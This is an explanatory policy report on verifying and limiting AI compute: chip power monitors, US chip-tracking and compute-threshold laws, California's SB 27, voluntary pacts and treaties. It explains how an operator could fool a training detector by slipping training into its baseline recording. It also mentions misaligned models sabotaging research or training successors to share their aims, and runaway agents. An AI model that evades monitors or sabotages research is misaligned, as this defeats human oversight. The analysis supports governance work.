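Kimpson trained a program to recognize permitted activity and flag everything else, so it did not need examples of cheating. He clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the electric current for 23 hours. The permitted activity was serving a language model or sitting idle. In the main test, he hid 188 bursts of training among the permitted activity, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The program caught all of them, usually within about 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

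This is a promising result from a very small test. If every chip in a data center of 100,000 had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Real training runs may be easier to pick out, because they keep thousands of chips working in sync, while false alarms on separate chips would probably come at different times. Kimpson could not test this because he used one chip and a model with 168 million adjustable numbers, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. He also did not test an operator who kept adjusting the disguise to beat the monitor.

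The recording of permitted work is the monitor's weak point. If the recording leaves out something the operator is allowed to do, the monitor raises constant alarms, so the error is obvious. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still detected undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Verifiers would have to control the recording closely or make it on their own chips.

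Other designs monitor the connections between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, not yet built, that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips in a way both sides could trust. Verifiers could later use the record to check the owner's account of the chips' work.

Governments could also make forbidden work impractical by limiting the speed of connections between chips, which matters more for large training runs than for serving customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow such limits. Where no method gave enough assurance, it would require owners to switch their chips off while inspectors made sure they stayed off. A shutdown is hard to cheat, but it also stops useful work. IFP warns that without better verification,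 an agreement to slow AI development could in practice become an agreement to halt it.

Better monitoring methods would be cheap to develop by the industry's standards. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for testing them would cost tens of millions of dollars. That is around a thousandth of the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt of data center capacity. Developers may face a bigger expense later if they have to change data centers that are already running.

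Even a perfect way to tell training from serving would not be enough to verify a limit on research. AI agents that do research run the same way as AI agents that work for customers, and safety research can look the same as capability research. A rule that limited the share of computing used for research would therefore require both sensors on a company's chips and access to its internal records.

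Governments can already monitor chips within their own countries. A regulator can demand documents, question employees and fine a company that lies. IFP therefore thinks domestic rules may not need new technology. Governments have no such power over a foreign rival's companies, so the hardest technical problems arise mainly in agreements between countries.

### US law on tracking chips

The Chip Security Act would be the main American law on tracking AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors brought the Supermicro smuggling case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill. The House's final version of the bill includes the Act, and Congress was on track to pass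 the bill within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Act was not yet law on 9 December.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of such a law that the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. The department could choose on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks with a trusted server. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The final wording may differ.

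The amendment would help to enforce export controls and could give the US government a partial registry of chips abroad. It would not direct the department to require a remote kill switch or any physical change to the chips. Its requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, so it would not show how fast American companies were building at home. It would also not show what any chip was computing.

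In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticizes the version of the bill that the House committee approved in March. The bill calls for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on surprise, and she expects powerful AI to arrive before the bill's deadlines. She notes that she has no legal training. Her point about surprise is sound, and the Commerce Department could act on it by choosing random dates for the audits.

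The law would cost the government little. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), expected BIS to need ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not personally check hundreds of thousands of chips, so the system would depend on automatic checks and companies' statements. The estimate gives little information about what exporters would pay, because they already need licenses and CBO did not count new license conditions as a cost imposed on business.

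### Reporting duties based on training compute

Other laws apply when a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Lawmakers chose this measure because a developer can calculate it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce serious risks | Duties began in August 2025 |
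| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second | Report training plans, safety tests and large clusters to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Report critical safety incidents; larger developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law. All these laws rely on developers to calculate and report their own compute.

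Biden's order came closest to a warning system for chip build-ups, because it covered clusters equal to about 50,000 H100s or more, whether or not anyone had trained a model on them. The California and EU AI laws don't require companies to report ordering or installing chips. Separate EU rules, adopted to save energy, require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power use every year. That threshold is one twentieth the size of the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find.

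A threshold for single training runs also misses most research. Developers test new ideas in many smaller runs, which together can use more compute than the final training run. A company could therefore greatly speed up its research without starting another reportable run.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. IFP notes that training may be getting at least ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in two years, and 1,000 H100s could do that in about six days at peak speed. Lowering the threshold to match would cover many more developers, including some with sites too small for satellites to find. The leading developers would still cross a fixed threshold, because they use the most compute. Thresholds are therefore much better at identifying the first company to reach a dangerous capability than at identifying later ones.

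## Agreements and laws to limit the pace

To slow AI development, developers have to agree on a limit or a government has to impose one; knowing how many chips a rival has is not enough. In the second half of 2026, the idea of a limit went from an open letter by AI companies' employees to a bill in the California legislature. Nearly all the proposals would restrict what developers do with their chips but not how many they order.

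### What one company can achieve alone

In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize and makes the world only somewhat safer. Suppose one of three racing labs cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the level that would be best for the three labs together. The other two ease off from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Smaller sacrifices have similarly modest effects:

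| Research share | Catastrophe probability if one lab adopts it | Catastrophe probability if all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

The two other labs account for two thirds of the original hazard. If they had carried on at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 61 percent, so their easing off lowers it only slightly further. They ease off because each now has only one serious competitor. The slow lab would finish about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about 1 percent. With a smaller prize, rivals might not ease off at all. Gan finds that they would then speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

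Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also reduces risk less than one might hope. If every lab had to double its safety share from 5 to 10 percent, racing labs would raise their research share to 59 percent, leaving less for customers, and the risk would fall only to 67.5 percent. Better safety research has the same problem. If each month of it taught researchers 25 percent more and the labs kept their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But safer models make speed less risky, so the labs would go faster and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, this added speed cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

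### Promises without a speed limit

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

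OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing it was easy because it committed them to nothing, but it may still have been useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger falls within a certain range, two companies will hold back if each expects the other to, and public statements can help create that expectation. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman also said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

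In September the lawmakers behind the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois asked AI developers to sign a pact with one another. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, describes an independently verified agreement under which developers would slow down until safety research caught up. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the three lawmakers wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe.

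*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper, had already described how such a pact might work. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause related research and notify the others, which would also pause until they had suitable safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the first developer to find a danger would have to report a result that would cost it money, which gives developers a reason not to test too thoroughly.

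The companies have so far signed a much weaker agreement. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would provide further checks.

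Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Gan notes that it has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and does not require companies to publish audit results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest buyers of chips, did not sign.

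Audits could still catch careless testing like the testing that preceded the attack on Hugging Face, but they would not change what a lab gains by being first. In Gan's model, the risk would remain at 54 percent even if the accord led every lab to put a quarter of its compute into safety. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Codifying them would make the checks binding but leave each company free to choose its speed.

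### A delay before a model can help build its successor

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company kept its promises, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

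Only the first step has bound anyone so far. Anthropic committed to it on its own and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei wrote that governments and companies need not take the steps strictly in order, and that some would be much harder than others. The evaluators make the other steps possible, but reporting that a company is moving too fast achieves little unless someone has defined "too fast".

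In November Amodei outlined five principles for a law to limit the pace of AI development. Companies would have to assess their risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set speed limits that stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then build still better ones. He considers stopping AI development altogether both infeasible and undesirable.

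One kind of speed limit is a delay before a company may use a new model in its own research. Amodei calls this a "waiting period", according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). During the wait, the company could test the model and sell it to customers, but could not use it to design the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests nine months. If a developer finished a better model every three months, its researchers would always be using a model three generations behind the newest.

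The delay has little effect when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. When progress is fast, the old model is much weaker, so the delay slows research far more. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly can therefore accept the rule without expecting it to slow research much. The delay also lets the public gain experience with a model before the company relies on it for research, and it postpones the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

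Auditors enforcing the rule would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An engineer who asks a new model to fix a bug in training software is clearly using it for research, but one who asks it to summarize a meeting about that software may not be. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with practice. It would like exceptions for testing and safety work, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

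### California's cap on research

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) would legally require both the delay and a limit on research compute. State senator Josh Becker announced the bill on 7 December 2026 with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, White quotes Becker as saying that "the race dynamic is fueling nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks".

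SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that there are five such developers. From 1 April 2027, each could use only a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and AI agents. Each would also have to wait before using a new model for research. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit progress in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety.

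Becker has not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait, and the percentage matters a great deal. In Gan's scenario, a cap of 25 percent would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 22 months and lower the risk from 75 to 66 percent. A cap of 5 percent would lengthen it to 33 months and lower the risk to 40 percent. Anthropic spends well over half of its compute budget on research, so even a 25 percent cap would be a drastic change for the company, yet in the model it would lengthen the takeoff by only about four months.

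Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, but they list several ways around it. The most serious is the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Training methods have improved so much that a new model below the threshold can probably outperform an older, larger one whose delay has ended. A company could avoid the delay, and perhaps the cap, by doing its research with the smaller new model. Lifland and colleagues want to remove or revise the exemption.

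A developer could also let a startup do the research. Small companies could use the newest models without waiting, and their discoveries might get back to the developer. The bill also lets each developer choose how to count its operations, so a company with several kinds of chips could pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their compute, but the bill requires independent checks of those reports only from October 2028, eighteen months after the cap begins. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers is May 2027. If he is right, the checks would start more than a year too late. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, a companion bill, AB 1, could help fill the gap by embedding evaluators in frontier companies.

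The fines may also be too low. A court could impose up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of worldwide revenue if that is more, but the bill also leaves this percentage blank. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would be about half a percent of its revenue. A company that expected to win the race by cheating would gladly pay that. Supporters can reply that legislators have time to fix all of these problems, since the session begins in earnest only in January. They can also reply that employees who object to cheating could report it. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify a company's use of compute if the penalties were harsh.

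Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it in Congress by early December. Other California legislators want to go further than Becker. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

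The AI Futures Project has proposed a version of the cap that would be harder to evade. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. They would also have to publish their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mostly check whether the company had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. However, companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

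A government could also limit the danger directly. In the AI Futures Project's preferred system, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster if it made its models safer. In the project's worked example, this would cut the probability of an AI takeover from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. But 1 percent a month is a very loose limit compared with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The estimates would also depend on judgment, so a company could lobby to lower them, and a government could inflate them to punish a company it disliked.

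### Limits across borders

International proposals must restrain governments that distrust one another, so they rely more on physical control of chips. *AI 2040: Plan A*, an earlier proposal by the AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in which countries convert data centers to run models but not train them. All AI research would become public, which would make secret progress harder and remove much of the reward for being first. In Gan's model, labs slow down for the same reason when every finding is published immediately.

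Plan A estimates that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, compared with about a year for American rules alone. A long agreement would also build up a large overhang of chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would keep either side from counting on its stock of chips if the agreement failed.

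A stricter draft treaty from 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's current law, and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s at a monitored site. The drafters chose such a small number because 16 H100s would need about a year at peak speed to reach the training limit. A group that size is far too small for satellites to detect, so the treaty depends on tracking chips from the factory and finding hidden ones.

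The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian control, but they consider a race to superintelligence worse. They also concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. The treaty's main technical weakness is that better training methods let developers do more below any fixed limit, so it restricts research as well as training.

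### Limiting the orders themselves

None of the American proposals would limit chip orders. Amodei's steps and SB 27 deal with research and releases, and the letter's signatories asked only for tools. The accord does not limit orders either, and one of its signatories, Nvidia, makes its money by selling chips. Trump backed building more data centers on the same occasion, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The AI Futures Project lists the supply of compute as something a government could target, but does not include it among its four main options for the United States. The draft treaty comes closest to limiting orders, because it would restrict where new chips could go and give buyers far less reason to order them. Export controls already limit purchases, but only by foreign buyers.

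In Gan's equation for the pace of progress, research depends on the research share multiplied by total compute. A government could therefore limit either one. Gan does not compare the two, but his equation gives the following takeoff periods:

| Limit | Takeoff period |
|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Research share capped at 25% | 22 months |
| Compute frozen at its starting level, research share still 50% | 32 months |
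| Compute frozen, but labs raise their research share to 95% | 23 months |
| Compute frozen and research share capped at 25% | 45 months |

A cap on the share of compute that labs spend on research slows them only a little, because their total compute keeps doubling every six months. If a rule halves the share, a lab is back to its old amount of research compute six months later. A freeze on total compute prevents this, but a lab can defeat much of the freeze by moving chips from serving customers to research. The cap closes that loophole, so the two limits together achieve far more than either does alone.

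A freeze on compute is much harder to impose than a ban on new orders. Chips typically start running one or two years after a developer orders them, so a ban on new orders at the beginning of an 18-month takeoff would not prevent most of the growth in compute. To freeze compute, the government would have to stop deliveries under existing contracts or act well before the dangerous period began.

A cap on the share of compute used for research could even increase chip orders. Once a developer reaches a 25 percent cap, it can add a gigawatt of research compute only by installing four gigawatts in total. At Epoch AI's standard cost, that is $152 billion instead of $38 billion. If customers would pay for the other three gigawatts, the developer has a reason to order all four, and its rivals may feel they have to match the order. If demand is weak, the extra cost will discourage the developer from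 ordering.

A purchase limit would have other advantages. An outsider can count chips more easily than judge what a company's agents are working on, and a rival government can see that a data center has not been built. Fewer chips would leave less computing power available for a sudden surge in AI capabilities. Developers would also have smaller debts, so they could better afford a long pause. But the limit would take chips away from hospitals, businesses and safety researchers as well as from capability research. It would have to cover every large buyer, or the chips one company gave up would go to another. It would also need regular adjustment, because a limit in gigawatts would allow more computing each year as chips improved.

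### Antitrust, incumbents and lost benefits

Competitors that agree to delay better products may be breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous structures, but the Court would not accept that competition itself was harmful. Courts could respond the same way to a private pact between AI companies to slow down. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

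Safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law than joint limits on products. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance under which officials weigh the benefits and harms of certain joint ventures and standards instead of condemning them automatically. Even the accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards. A law such as SB 27 largely avoids the problem, since each company would be obeying the state and not making a deal with its rivals. An antitrust exemption for private agreements would be riskier, because executives who meet to discuss research limits could also discuss prices. Gan does not claim that his model shows an exemption would be harmless.

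Some critics expect pacing laws to protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills restrict only frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This is a good answer for startups, which could grow freely until they reached the billion-dollar threshold, but it is less convincing for a large company trying to catch up. If research were capped at 25 percent of each developer's computing capacity, a developer with 4 gigawatts could use 1 gigawatt for research, while one with 1 gigawatt could use only 0.25. The smaller developer could no longer make up the difference by serving fewer customers. A limit on chip purchases would favor incumbents even more if it froze each company at its current size, though a regulator could reduce the problem by giving every developer the same ceiling.

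Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But if that delay lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, many times more than it lost. The delay would save more lives than it lost as long as it lowered that chance by more than about 0.075 percentage points.

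People who think the danger is tiny, or that extra time would not reduce it, have a coherent reason to oppose limiting the pace. A cap on research would preserve some of the benefits of AI, because it would free chips to run existing models for customers. A treaty that made owners switch off their chips would lose those benefits too.

### What happens if China does not slow down

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn much from American models and methods. On this view, the United States could use most of a year for safety work and speed up again if China came close. Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 might, "quite optimistically", provide about that much time.

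The plan depends on the government noticing a Chinese advance early and on companies being able to restart quickly. The government could miss a hidden training run. But racing has a similar weakness, because American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If a company built a very capable model tomorrow, China might steal it soon afterwards. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when its lead matters most.

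After about a year, the argument for slowing down alone becomes much weaker, and the American and Chinese governments would have to cooperate. They have cooperated little on AI so far. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step affected how fast companies developed AI. Talks in July 2026 exposed the two sides' disagreement over distillation.

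The most concrete recent step was the White House's move to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, made during a Chinese state visit to the United States in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it, although he also wants Washington to keep its export controls, which Beijing resents. A hotline could help during an event like the attack on Hugging Face, when a government might otherwise mistake runaway agents for a deliberate foreign attack. It would not let either side check the other's training runs, and by early December neither had announced a limit on training runs or on its chip purchases.
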